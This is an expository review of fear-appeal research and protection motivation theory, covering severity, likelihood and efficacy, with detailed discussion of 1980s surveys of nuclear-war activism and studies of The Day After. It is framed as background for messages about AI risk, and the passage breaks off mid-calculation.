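# Fear, efficacy and intentions to act against nuclear war: the protection motivation studies and their use for messages about AI risk

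## The theory of fear appeals before it reached nuclear war (1953–1983)

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to move people to a recommended action. Examples include a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet and a leaflet that describes what a nuclear strike would do to the reader's city, then asks the reader to write to Congress. Protection motivation theory, which the American psychologist Ronald Rogers published in 1975 and revised in 1983, proposes that people who receive such a message judge both the threat and the recommended action, and that these judgments determine their intention to protect themselves.

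Rogers developed protection motivation theory with health campaigns in mind. In the 1980s psychologists used it to study why people who expected to die in a nuclear war did almost nothing to prevent one. These people might not have found the threat terrible enough, or they might have thought that nothing they could do would help. The same question now arises with advanced artificial intelligence, where campaigners again describe a catastrophe and ask the public to act. The nuclear studies are usually summarized as showing that efficacy (roughly, the belief that action works and that one can take it) predicted people's intentions better than the severity of the threat did. That summary may be too simple, and checking it requires knowing what psychologists meant by "efficacy", "severity" and "predicted", a vocabulary that comes from earlier research on dental hygiene, tetanus vaccination and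 smoking.

### From dental hygiene to danger control

For *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Janis and Feshbach (1953) prepared three versions of a fifteen-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene, all with the same speaker. Each gave the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice about caring for the teeth. The strong version emphasized pain, disease and bodily damage. The moderate version described the same dangers in a flatter, more factual way, and the minimal version hardly mentioned them. The experimenters divided 200 Connecticut high-school students into three lecture groups and a control group that heard a talk about the human eye. The students answered questionnaires a week before the lecture, immediately after it and a week later.

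The frightening material upset people, but all three groups learned the facts equally well. Students who heard the strong version found it more interesting and of higher quality, but they also disliked it more and complained about it more. The minimal group made the largest changes to its dental habits in response to the advice, while the strong group showed no significant change. The minimal group was also the most resistant to a counter-argument that the experimenters presented a week later.

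Janis and Feshbach proposed that if the lecture left listeners tense and its advice didn't reassure them, they would want to ignore the threat or play it down. Psychologists came to call this defensive avoidance. The study doesn't quite support the cruder rule that many people took from it, that too much fear backfires, because the strong group failed to improve but didn't get worse. Janis and Feshbach also made their conclusion conditional, saying that a strong appeal loses force if it creates tension "without adequately satisfying the need for reassurance", so a terrifying lecture with a convincing remedy might have worked well.

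Later experiments did not settle the matter. Boster and Mongeau (1984), in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, reviewed thirty years of them and reported that more fear sometimes produced more compliance, sometimes less, and sometimes made no difference. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, varied how frightening a message about tetanus was and whether it gave a specific plan for getting the shot or only a general recommendation. Fear improved people's attitudes toward inoculation and strengthened their stated intentions, but it did not increase the number who got the shot. The specific plan did increase that number, although some level of arousal was necessary before anyone acted at all. A belief that predicts people's intentions may therefore not predict what they do.

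Psychologists had several explanations. The drive account held that fear is unpleasant and people change their attitudes or behavior to get rid of it, so more fear should persuade more. According to the resistance account, more fear should persuade less, because frightened people stop attending to the message. By 1967 Janis himself had moved to a compromise, an inverted U, in which moderate fear persuades best because people ignore the warning when they feel too little and brood and deny when they feel too much. The problem is that Janis and Leventhal let the best amount of fear vary with the content, the situation and the listener's personality. An experimenter who finds that persuasion rises steadily with fear can therefore always say that the messages never got past the peak.

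Howard Leventhal offered a better idea in 1970 and returned to it in *Fear appeals and persuasion* (1971). He distinguished two responses to fear. In danger control, a person attends to the threat and looks for ways to avert it, while in fear control, the person attends to the feeling and looks for ways to stop it. A smoker who reads about lung cancer in a magazine and calls a clinic is controlling the danger. A smoker who throws the magazine away is controlling the fear, and will feel better for a while without reducing the risk of cancer. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, later built a new model on this distinction.

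The theory, however, was hard to use. Leventhal expected that fear would usually help persuasion, but he did not specify how danger control and fear control interact. Rogers objected that the theory did not identify which features of a message set off each process, and that its terms were too loose to yield precise predictions. Boster and Mongeau go further, arguing that an explanation compatible with every possible result of a fear-appeal experiment is unfalsifiable and so of little scientific value. Their criticism of the 1970 theory seems fair, but it does not undermine the observation about smokers and magazines.

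### Rogers's three judgments

Rogers stopped treating the amount of fear in a message as one quantity. A frightening message usually carries several pieces of information together, and an experimenter who compares a "high fear" version with a "low fear" version may have changed all of them at once. In his 1975 theory he separated out three:

- how bad the event would be, which he called noxiousness and which later writers mostly call severity;
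- how probable the event is if the person does nothing about it, which is likelihood (the theory also uses the word vulnerability);
- whether a response exists that would reduce or remove the danger, which is response efficacy.

Each piece of information in the message prompts a matching judgment in the audience. For example, a message that describes a more severe event leads people to judge the event as more severe. These judgments combine into what Rogers called protection motivation, the drive to act against the threat, which shapes the person's attitude toward the recommended action. That attitude depends mainly on the judgments, and fear plays a smaller part than in older accounts.

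In the 1975 version the three judgments multiply. Suppose that someone rates each on a scale from 0 to 1. She thinks a certain disaster would be as bad as anything could be (severity 1.0), moderately unlikely (likelihood 0.3), and almost impossible to do anything about (response efficacy 0.1). Her protection motivation is

1.0 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

A campaigner who convinces her that the recommended action has a fair chance of working, and so raises efficacy to 0.5, multiplies her motivation by five:

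1.0 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Showing her more horrifying pictures would not increase her motivation, because she already rates severity at the top of the scale. Persuading her that the disaster was certain would increase it, but only to 0.10 if efficacy stayed at 0.1. If she thought the action wholly useless, the product would be zero however bad or likely the disaster looked. Rogers took the multiplication from expectancy-value theories, in which motivation depends on how much people value an outcome and how far they expect their behavior to bring it about. In those theories too, there is no motivation if either factor is zero.

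The example gives two separate reasons for talking about efficacy. The first is that this woman's severity score is already at its maximum, which would matter under almost any rule for combining the judgments. The second applies only if people multiply the three judgments. A low score then limits the effect of the other two, so the campaigner should work on whichever judgment is lowest. If people add the judgments instead, raising efficacy by 0.4 does exactly as much good as raising likelihood by 0.4, and a person who thinks action is hopeless may still be fairly motivated because the danger is so bad and so near.

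### How an experiment could tell

To find out, researchers had to vary the judgments separately. Hass, Bagley and Rogers (1975) did this in *Coping with the Energy Crisis*, a study of how to persuade consumers to use less energy. They tested messages on 60 undergraduates, using a two-by-two factorial design in which the messages described an energy crisis as either bad or mild and as either probable or improbable.

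A main effect is the average difference one factor makes across all levels of the other. If students who read about a bad crisis intended to save more energy, on average, than students who read about a mild one, severity had a main effect. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that students who read about a bad and probable crisis scored 8 out of 10 on intention to save energy and the other three groups all scored 4. Severity would have a main effect of 2 points, since the bad-crisis groups average 6 and the mild-crisis groups average 4. But the whole difference would come from the students who read that the crisis was probable, which the main effect alone would not show.

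If severity, likelihood and efficacy are multiplied, they should interact. Severity should matter more when likelihood is high, efficacy should matter more when both are high, and if any one of the three is zero, changing the other two should have no effect. An additive model predicts main effects and no interactions.

All this concerns factors that the experimenter manipulated by deciding who read which message. If people were assigned to groups at random and the groups then differ in their intentions, the messages caused the difference. Many studies use a cheaper method, which is to ask people how severe they think the threat is, how effective they think action would be and what they intend to do, and then compute correlations among the answers. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measurements rise and fall together; 0 means that they don't. Suppose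 a survey finds that people who believe protest is effective also tend to protest. The correlation alone doesn't show why. The belief may have led them to protest, or they may have come to believe in protest by taking part, as people generally do with things they spend their free time on, or having politically active friends may have produced both.

Correlations also mislead when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 95 of 100 people rate a disaster at the very top of the severity scale, severity hardly varies, so it can hardly correlate with anything. The weak correlation doesn't show that severity is unimportant to them, and severity may be what keeps the whole group worried.

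Boster and Mongeau pooled 40 experiments with 7,016 participants and found that the fear level of the message correlated with the fear people reported at 0.36 on average, and at between 0.17 and 0.81 in single experiments. So many people who got the "high fear" version weren't especially frightened. On the simplest version of the drive account, the correlation between message and attitude is the correlation between message and fear multiplied by the correlation between fear and attitude. If fear correlated with attitude at 0.4 (again an invented figure), the message would correlate with attitude at only 0.36 × 0.4, or about 0.14. A weak result may therefore mean either that fear does little to change attitudes or that the message didn't frighten people much.

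Crude questionnaires make the figures smaller still. About a third of those experiments measured fear with a single question, and Boster and Mongeau estimated that correcting for the noise in such a measure would raise the average correlation from 0.36 to about 0.50. This noise also affects any comparison between two beliefs. A researcher who measures efficacy with six questions and severity with one biases the comparison toward efficacy.

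### The multiplication rule fails

Rogers and Ronald Mewborn tested the three components together in *Fear Appeals and Attitude Change* (1976), with messages on smoking, driving safety and venereal disease. Response efficacy had a main effect. People who learned that the recommended practice worked well formed stronger intentions to adopt it. But they did not find the three-way interaction that the multiplicative formula predicted.

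Rogers (1985) returned to the formula in a smaller study, *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*. He gave 89 undergraduates information about a hypothetical danger and varied its severity, its likelihood and the efficacy of the response. Intentions rose with each of the three, and the pattern fitted addition well and multiplication not at all. The result calls for some caution, because students reasoning about an imaginary danger have nothing to be afraid of, and Rogers himself allowed that people facing real dangers are less logical. Still, it is hard to read it as anything but a defeat for the multiplicative rule, which Rogers had proposed. Severity also raised intentions when it had room to vary, which contradicts any general claim that it does not affect them.

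### Self-efficacy enters

Rogers's 1975 theory treated the "availability and effectiveness" of a response as one component, which did not separate whether the response works from whether the person can carry it out. A smoker may be quite sure that quitting prevents cancer and equally sure that she cannot quit. The psychologist Albert Bandura had developed a theory around people's belief that they can carry out a response, which he called self-efficacy, and others were finding that this belief was associated with changes in behavior. Beck and Frankel, whose 1981 account Boster and Mongeau summarize, argued that fear did not matter, only whether a message depicted a threat that was real and that people could control. On their view, a strong appeal fails when it makes the threat look uncontrollable, which would explain the dental lecture without invoking defensive avoidance. Their view also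 implies that a frightening message can do harm by lowering people's confidence in the remedy.

Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, added self-efficacy to the theory and tested the revised version. They had 153 undergraduate smokers read made-up essays that looked like educational material. The essays varied in how they described four things: the probability of the health consequences of smoking, the severity of those consequences, how much quitting would reduce the risk, and the reader's ability to control the habit. The experimenters then asked the students about their intentions to quit.

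Likelihood, response efficacy and self-efficacy each had a main effect on intentions, and self-efficacy also interacted with likelihood and response efficacy. The paper's abstract reports no effect of severity, perhaps because undergraduates in 1983 already knew that lung cancer is serious. The caution about ceiling effects therefore applies to this experiment, which did the most to give coping beliefs their prominence.

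Maddux and Rogers interpreted the interaction as the result of two strategies that people use when they meet a fear appeal, which they named "precaution" and "hyperdefensiveness". The names roughly suggest that people protect themselves without first checking that every consideration favors doing so, either out of prudence or because the danger has put them on edge. Maddux and Rogers inferred these strategies from a pattern in the students' answers and did not observe anyone adopting them. The pattern also rests on rather few people. If each of the four factors had two versions, as is usual, there were sixteen combinations and fewer than ten smokers for each.

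Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory*, a review of the theory and its later uses, cites this experiment for the claim that self-efficacy is the strongest predictor of intention. The experiment used 153 students and a set of essays about cigarettes, which is limited support for such a general claim. The same review lists computer security studies in which the ranking changes from one task to the next, so a claim that one component predicts best should specify the action. Self-efficacy was the only component that did not predict whether people intended to adopt anti-spyware software, while only self-efficacy and response efficacy directly affected the intention to back up data.

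### The revised model of 1983

In the same year Rogers published the version of the theory that most later researchers used. It groups the judgments into two appraisals. In the threat appraisal, the person weighs how bad and how likely the danger is against the rewards of carrying on as before. In the coping appraisal, the person weighs the two kinds of efficacy against the drawbacks of the protective action. Rogers no longer required all the components to be multiplied together, and researchers could test each one on its own.

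| Component | Meaning | For a smoker | Effect on motivation to protect oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the event would be | Lung cancer kills | Raises it |
| Likelihood | How probable the event is | I could well get it | Raises it |
| Rewards | What the person gains by not changing | I enjoy smoking, and my friends smoke | Lowers it |
| Response efficacy | Whether the action would reduce the danger | Quitting cuts the risk | Raises it |
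| Self-efficacy | Whether one is able to carry out the action | I could quit | Raises it |
| Response cost | What the action costs in time, money, effort or standing | Withdrawal would be miserable | Lowers it |

In the full model, fear still links the threat judgments to the motivation to act. Newcastle University notes that many researchers use a shorter version that leaves out fear and the rewards. The shorter version is convenient because a questionnaire has to cover only five components, but it lacks the part of the theory that explains why someone who fully accepts a warning might still prefer not to change.

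Rogers also used "intention" in a fairly modest sense, to mean a person's stated plan to act. Experimenters usually record it minutes after the person has read the message. Whether the person then acts depends partly on factors that the tetanus study identified, such as whether anyone has given them a specific plan.

Everything in the table concerns one person. The smoker's own lungs are at risk, and if she quits, her risk falls whatever other smokers do. The energy crisis of 1975 was a different sort of threat. A student could turn down the heating easily and without much discomfort, so self-efficacy would be high and response cost low, but this would have no noticeable effect on a national shortage. If a researcher asks that student whether saving energy "works", the student's answer will depend on whether he takes the question to be about his own thermostat or everybody's.

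## Surveys of who acted against nuclear war and who did not (1983–1986)

Nuclear war is more like the energy crisis than like lung cancer, because one citizen can easily write to Congress but one letter changes almost nothing. On June 12, 1982, about three-quarters of a million people marched through New York City for nuclear disarmament. The march was the largest of its kind, but Darland (1985) pointed out in *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism* that it drew perhaps a third of one percent of the US population. Psychologists wanted to know how the marchers differed from everyone else.

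In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the social psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) drew on more than 50 studies, mainly surveys of American adults going back to 1945. People asked to describe a nuclear war described fire, dust and no survivors. About 70 percent rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s. People surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and a sample in Chicago put it at one in two. Fiske multiplied the lower figure by the near-certainty of death and concluded that Americans gave themselves about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

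Despite expecting this, these people seldom thought or worried about it, though they reported fear and sadness when an interviewer raised the subject. Seventy-seven percent supported a mutual freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. But Fiske writes that "most people do nothing," meaning that they didn't write letters, sign petitions, or join or donate to organizations.

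### Suppressed fear or ordinary inactivity

Fiske opens her review with a friend who has cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend rarely worries and lives normally. Some people call her brave, and others say she is denying reality. She represents the average American, and psychologists disagreed about the average American in much the same way.

On one reading, people were terrified and had pushed the terror out of their minds. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called this "psychic numbing". It is roughly what Leventhal meant by fear control, but across a whole country. If this reading is right, campaigners who show people more horror may only make them suppress their fear more.

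The other, less dramatic reading is that most people pay little attention to politics and rarely do more than vote, so their failure to campaign against nuclear war needs no special explanation. They also saw little reason to think that campaigning would work. Fiske leans toward this reading. *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1987), a later version of the review, describes the gap between belief and action as "not at all surprising" by the standards of other political issues.

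Fiske also defended the ordinary citizen's rationality. Even when an event would be enormous, someone who correctly judges that they have only a tiny chance of affecting it makes no mistake by not acting. She suspected that psychologists who were active on nuclear issues overestimated how disturbed everyone else was, because people tend to assume that others share their attitudes. She added that whether citizen action helps to prevent nuclear war is not an empirical question. That seems too strong, since historians can study whether past campaigns changed arms policy, but in 1986 nobody could have shown that the inactive majority was wrong.

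In-depth interviews with a representative sample would be a better way to tell suppressed fear from ordinary inactivity than counting letters and donations. Even if people wrote equally few letters about missiles and taxes, fear could be the reason in the first case and boredom in the second. Long conversations should bring out suppressed fear even in people who sound calm on the telephone, whereas people who are merely inattentive should have little to reveal. Clinicians had found deep fear in some of their patients, but people who choose a therapist known for peace activism aren't typical. Fiske wrote that apparently no study had yet combined depth with a representative sample.

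*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut thesis, measured denial directly to see whether it helps explain who intends to act. It used structural modeling, which checks whether a proposed diagram of causes fits the correlations in the data. In the model that fit, denial and a sense of power over political events each had a direct effect on intentions. Both readings may therefore be partly right. The support is modest, however, because other diagrams would usually fit the correlations too.

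People can also be calm for other reasons. In a preliminary survey that Fiske describes, Hamilton and colleagues sorted people by their stance toward the threat. "Romanticists" trusted human goodness to prevent a war and reported little anxiety. "Altruistic fatalists" also reported little anxiety, but they thought war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, and tried to do some good in the world in the meantime. Both groups would answer a question about worry similarly, but a message that protest works would address only the fatalists' reason for staying out of politics.

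### Preventable or survivable

Tyler and McGraw (1983) reported the most informative early comparison in *The Threat of Nuclear War*, using the local sample in Chicago. They studied two ways of acting on the danger. Antinuclear activists tried to prevent a war, often by modest means such as writing to a member of Congress or donating to a campaign. Survivalists prepared to live through one by building shelters, storing food and water or planning an evacuation.

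Tyler and McGraw used four questions from an established University of Michigan scale to measure political efficacy, the belief that citizens, or oneself, can influence government in general. They used a separate scale, which they called "war preventability", for beliefs about nuclear war in particular, and asked people to report their own antinuclear behavior. They also asked about the likelihood of nuclear war, worry, responsibility and people's control over their lives. The table compares their results, as Fiske reports them, with her description of the ordinary citizen.

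| | Ordinary citizen | Antinuclear activist | Survivalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can citizens prevent nuclear war? | No | Yes | No |
| Could I survive one? | No | No | Yes |
| How likely is it? | Fairly unlikely | More likely, in some studies | Relatively likely |
| Worry | Seldom | More, in some studies | Little |
| Political efficacy | Low | High | Low |

Activists and survivalists therefore both believed that they could do something, but they disagreed about what people could do. Both groups would have answered yes to "Is there anything you can do about nuclear war?", so a questionnaire with only that question would have missed the disagreement. A strong sense of efficacy, if it led to action at all, led to whichever action the person thought effective, which is a good reason to distrust any general claim that efficacy leads to action against nuclear war.

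The survivalists also complicate the separation of threat from coping in Rogers's theory. Someone who believes that a shelter will save her family judges the response to be effective, and this belief also lowers her judgment of how severe a war would be for them. This link may explain why survivalists could think war likely and not worry about it.

Both of Tyler and McGraw's efficacy scales correlated with antinuclear behavior, and war preventability correlated more strongly. Schatz (1991), in *Perceptions of efficacy and socio-political activism*, explains the difference with the principle of compatibility, which Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein had proposed for attitudes. Under this principle, a belief predicts behavior best when the questions about each are equally specific.

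A question about whether people can help prevent nuclear war can predict who will act against it in cases where a general scale of political efficacy predicts wrongly. For example, a man may be sure that his congressman would listen to him about farm subsidies, but also sure that nobody in Illinois can affect what Washington and Moscow do with their missiles. He scores high on the general scale and does nothing about nuclear war. Another man thinks that politicians ignore people like him, but that a large enough movement could still stop the arms race. He scores low on the general scale and goes to the march.

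By the same principle, still more general beliefs should predict activism less well. Tyler and McGraw linked activists' political efficacy to a broad sense of control over their own lives, which psychologists call internal locus of control. But in *Examination of psychological variables related to nuclear attitudes and nuclear activism*, a dissertation based on questionnaires from 233 people, internal locus of control was not significantly correlated with nuclear activism. This is the more common result. Schatz cites a review of 30 studies of locus of control and political action, in which 19 found no relationship, five found the expected one, four found the opposite and two gave contradictory results.

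There are two reasons to be cautious about the result on preventability. First, as Schatz points out, Tyler and McGraw didn't test whether the difference between their two correlations was statistically significant. Second, "preventable" is ambiguous. A person might think that diplomats can prevent a war, that a mass movement can, or that she can personally help, and later researchers had to distinguish these beliefs.

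Activists also thought that governments created the risk of war and that citizens could and should prevent it, whereas survivalists held historical forces responsible. Protection motivation theory has no component for a sense of responsibility. A woman may doubt that her letter will make a difference but write it because she thinks she ought to, and her action would be hard to explain in a study that measured only efficacy. A later survey of 140 adults, *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*, gives some support to the idea that responsibility matters. Moral responsibility distinguished peace activists from inactive people, as did perceived threat and the belief that particular tactics work.

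### Activists also saw a worse threat

Efficacy alone doesn't explain who acted, because activists and other people also disagreed about the danger. For *Citizens' Images of Nuclear War*, Fiske, Pratto and Pavelchak (1983) telephoned people in Pittsburgh and asked what came to mind when they thought of nuclear war. The typical answer contained about twice as much abstract material ("Death. Destruction. Chaos.") as concrete material, and more about damage to buildings than harm to people. Activists had more detailed and concrete images, such as people screaming and buildings on fire. They also thought about nuclear war more often, on the order of several minutes a day, while other people almost never did.

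The evidence is mixed on whether activists thought war more likely. Tyler and McGraw found that they did, and Milburn and Watanabe reported the same in a 1985 conference paper, but Fiske, Pratto and Pavelchak did not find this. Fiske suggests the results might conflict because imagining a war often may make it seem more probable, while working to prevent it may make it seem less so, especially to people who expect their work to succeed.

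In a master's thesis at Michigan State University, Darland measured threat and efficacy in the same people. She gave a long questionnaire to 34 activists, most of them from peace groups in East Lansing, and 59 nonactivists, including 39 students in a course on social movements. She measured activism with a 15-item scale covering how often people had done things such as protesting or seeking information, or whether they would be willing to. She then correlated the activism scale with each of her other scales across all 93 people.

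| Scale (possible range) | Activists' average | Nonactivists' average | Correlation with activism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of nuclear war (0–18) | 12.1 | 7.6 | 0.66 |
| Extent of destruction (0–24) | 21.5 | 18.7 | 0.34 |
| Severity (12–84) | 75.5 | 63.7 | 0.57 |
| Efficacy (13–91) | 67.1 | 56.9 | 0.50 |
| Effectiveness of protest tactics (0–12) | 7.0 | 5.8 | 0.50 |

A score of 9 on the likelihood scale means an even chance, so the average activist thought war was more likely than not, while the average nonactivist thought it was less likely than not. Activists also expressed more concern, and concern correlated with activism at 0.73. Activists felt about as depressed and helpless as nonactivists, but the groups differed on every other emotional question.

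Taken at face value, these figures contradict the common summary of the nuclear studies, because likelihood and severity both correlated with activism more strongly than efficacy did. But the names of the scales are misleading. The answers to Darland's original efficacy questions weren't consistent enough with one another, so she used factor analysis to regroup her agree-or-disagree items, putting together questions that people answered alike. The resulting severity scale includes "I get angry when I hear talk of a 'winnable' nuclear war," which measures anger at least as much as expected damage. The extent of destruction, a purer measure of expected damage, had the weakest correlation in the table, perhaps partly because nonactivists already scored 18.7 out of 24, which left little room for activists to score higher.

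The efficacy scale has the opposite problem. It includes questions about whether people follow the news and understand national issues, but omits the statement that enough people demonstrating could halt the arms race, which is a very clear measure of nuclear efficacy. That statement is instead part of the scale Darland called "Disagreement" (with Reagan's nuclear policy), which had the highest correlation with activism of any scale (0.74).

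Noise in the measures matters too. The four questions about protest tactics had a reliability of only 0.60, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent measurement, while the severity scale reached 0.90. The usual correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The activism scale had a reliability of 0.96, so for protest tactics the correction gives

0.50 / √(0.60 × 0.96) ≈ 0.66,

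and for severity

0.57 / √(0.90 × 0.96) ≈ 0.61.

The ranking reverses. With 93 people neither order deserves much confidence.

When Darland ran another factor analysis on 11 of her scales, she found a single factor, and one combined score correlated with activism at 0.84. People who thought war likely and terrible also tended to feel effective, disagree with Reagan and take part in ordinary politics. Her data support the claim that activists differed from nonactivists in both threat and efficacy, but one can't tell from them how much either belief mattered by itself. The activists were also nearly nine years older on average and had about two more years of education, and Darland called the study exploratory.

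Small samples and homemade scales remained a problem long afterwards. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) mapped 256 articles published after the Cold War and found renewed interest but not yet a coherent research community.

### Whether efficacy came before action

Even perfectly measured correlations between belief and protest would not have shown which caused the other, because psychologists asked activists about their beliefs after they had already acted. Someone who joined because a friend asked her to might have gained her sense of efficacy later, during two years among people who talked constantly about what citizens could do.

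Fiske's description of activists makes such a history plausible. They saw support for their activism among family, friends and role models, and they tended to take part in other political causes. If that support came first, changing people's beliefs about efficacy might do little unless their friends also supported activism.

The same difficulty affects the findings about threat, although people raise it less often. Nine of Darland's activists came from Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members showed films and gave talks about the medical effects of nuclear war. These activists would probably describe such a war as catastrophic whatever first drew them to the group. Vivid images of nuclear war could move people to act, or they could come from working on the subject every week. Fiske allows for both, writing that frequent thought apparently creates the concrete images and that the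 images presumably motivate people.

The stronger correlation for war preventability does not help to settle the direction of causation either. If campaigning builds confidence, a campaign against nuclear weapons should strengthen people's belief that citizens can prevent nuclear war more than their belief that government listens to them in general. Tyler and McGraw's pattern is therefore to be expected whether efficacy caused action or action caused efficacy.

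A researcher could measure people's beliefs first and then see who acts. This would rule out the possibility that the action produced the belief, but friends or previous activism could still have influenced both. Randomly assigning people to messages deals with those influences as well.

Fiske nevertheless concluded from the surveys that campaigners must pair frightening messages with solutions that people see as politically effective and within their ability. This advice is plausible and fits what Maddux and Rogers found when they varied messages to smokers. But the nuclear surveys compared people who already differed, and as Schatz says of his own data, such differences don't show how to give a sense of efficacy to someone who lacks it.

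## The Day After and the first test of protection motivation theory (1983–1986)

Surveys that compared activists with other people could not show whether a frightening message changes anyone's beliefs or plans. A 1983 television broadcast allowed something closer to a test. On November 20, ABC showed *The Day After*, a drama about people in and around Kansas City before, during and after a nuclear war. Over 80 million Americans watched it, according to *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986). Researchers knew about the broadcast weeks ahead, so some of them could question people beforehand. Dozens of studies followed and became the largest single source of data for Fiske's review.

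### A threat without a remedy

The film is only half of a fear appeal, because it describes a danger and recommends no action. In Rogers's terms, it gave viewers a great deal of information about severity but less about likelihood, since watching a fictional war doesn't teach viewers how probable a real one is. It also did nothing to raise response efficacy or self-efficacy. Fiske notes that it addressed neither nuclear policy nor whether political action works. If anything, it lowered viewers' opinions of some remedies, namely shelters, medical care and food supplies.

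The description "no recommended action" fits the film itself better than it fits the whole event, which included weeks of argument in the press and on the air. The film-makers at first said they took no position on nuclear weapons, but both supporters and opponents treated the film as an argument for a freeze, so a viewer could easily have inferred a recommendation. Television also carried a toll-free number for an antinuclear group.

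It is also unclear how frightening the film was. Viewers in one study called it disturbing, frightening, depressing and numbing. But *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), a telephone survey of parents the night after the broadcast, found that the film was "not very upsetting overall", with older children more upset than younger ones. The survey covered families with children aged 3 to 18, so it's a poor guide to adults watching alone. Fiske mentions an experiment suggesting that some of the distress came from the publicity, because people who expect a film to upset them are more easily upset by it.

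Under the multiplicative rule of 1975, a more horrifying threat can't strengthen people's intentions to act if they see no effective response, while under an additive rule it should still strengthen them a little. A third possibility is defensive avoidance, in which viewers would want to ignore the whole subject.

In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) predicted something like the third result, that viewers would have weaker intentions to stop nuclear war after the film than before because it would frighten them without showing a clear way to remove the threat. He and his co-authors gave questionnaires to 63 undergraduates before and after the broadcast, and to another 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers generally felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while non-viewers became more favorable toward nuclear warfare. Steyaert suggested that the surrounding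 programs and discussions had made non-viewers think more about nuclear war, but in less negative terms than viewers who had seen it acted out.

This result is odd, and Steyaert acknowledged that most other studies of the film had found nothing similar. It also concerns attitudes toward weapons and war, while the prediction was about intentions, for which the abstract reports no result.

### Efficacy fell and intentions rose

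A household survey did report on intentions. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) questioned people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. The design was quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers could compare viewers with non-viewers but did not decide who watched.

After the broadcast, people had less confidence that their own political actions could help prevent a nuclear war. They rated their chances of surviving such a war lower and had less desire to survive it. Their emotional reactions to the idea of nuclear war became more passive. Schofield and Pavelchak describe this pattern as "depressive". Estimates of the probability of nuclear war also changed, but the abstract doesn't give the direction.

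But people were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, and the increase was largest among those who had watched the film. Steyaert had predicted the opposite, and the result is hard to reconcile with the view that intentions simply follow efficacy.

The result is consistent with protection motivation theory. If people add their judgments of threat and efficacy together, as the students in Rogers's 1985 experiment did, a large rise in judged threat can outweigh a modest fall in judged efficacy. People who already thought they could do almost nothing also had little confidence to lose. The planned activities may also have been undemanding, such as sending for a pamphlet, which someone can intend to do even if she doubts that she can influence Moscow.

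The result might seem to contradict the surveys in which people with more efficacy were also more active. It doesn't, because those surveys compared different people at one time, while Schofield and Pavelchak compared the same people at two times. Here is an invented case with three people, whose beliefs and intentions run from 0 to 10:

| | Efficacy before | Intention before | Efficacy after | Intention after |
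|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Carol | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Both before and after the film, people with more efficacy had stronger intentions, with a correlation of 1. But everyone's efficacy fell by a point while their intention rose by a point. A researcher who saw only the correlation would have wrongly predicted that lower efficacy would bring lower intentions in all three people.

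The cause of the changes is less clear. Many of them appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity and controversy around the film, which is plausible, since people could hardly avoid hearing about it. But the changes could have other causes. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks on missiles in Europe, which might well have made people feel less able to prevent a war. Being questioned twice on the same subject can also change people's answers. The survey had no comparison group of Americans who had missed the controversy, and such a group would probably have been hard to find.

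The larger rise in intentions among viewers is better evidence that the film itself had an effect, but viewers chose to watch it. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* includes a study of the film that found no effects of exposure, though people with a greater sense of control over political events were more likely to watch. Schofield and Pavelchak could use their first survey to account for viewers' initial intentions. They could not rule out that the intentions of people who chose to watch would have risen anyway during a month of argument about nuclear war.

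### Why Fiske reported no change

Fiske reached a different conclusion from the same body of research. She wrote that the film had essentially no impact on people's attitudes toward arms control or defense spending, on their trust in leaders' handling of war and peace, on how likely they thought nuclear war was, or on their "personal political efficacy regarding war and peace issues".

She knew of Schofield and Pavelchak's work, so the disagreement needs some other explanation. Her review cites an earlier conference paper of theirs with nearly the same title as the 1989 article, and she thanks both of them for comments on her draft.

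Reports on the film agree that it left policy preferences unchanged. Fiske lists fourteen references for this finding, including two news stories, in *Time* and the *New York Times*, and Schofield and Pavelchak's own papers. She had good reason to expect this result, because political scientists had long found that the mass media seldom change people's political attitudes, and the public already favored a mutual freeze so heavily that support had little room to grow. Similarly, a 1970 study found that the documentary *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* made viewers more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war but did not change their policy preferences. Schofield and Pavelchak complained that pollsters had asked mostly about government policy, and that their reports had given the public the impression that the film had no effect on anything.

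The conflict is over efficacy and likelihood. Fiske gives fourteen references for her sentence about policy preferences but none for the next sentence, which is about efficacy and likelihood, so a reader can't tell how many of the studies measured either belief or how they measured it.

One possible explanation is that "the effect of the film" can mean two things. Suppose that average efficacy falls from 5 to 4 among viewers and also from 5 to 4 among non-viewers. The effect of watching is the difference between the two changes,

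(4 − 5) − (4 − 5) = 0,

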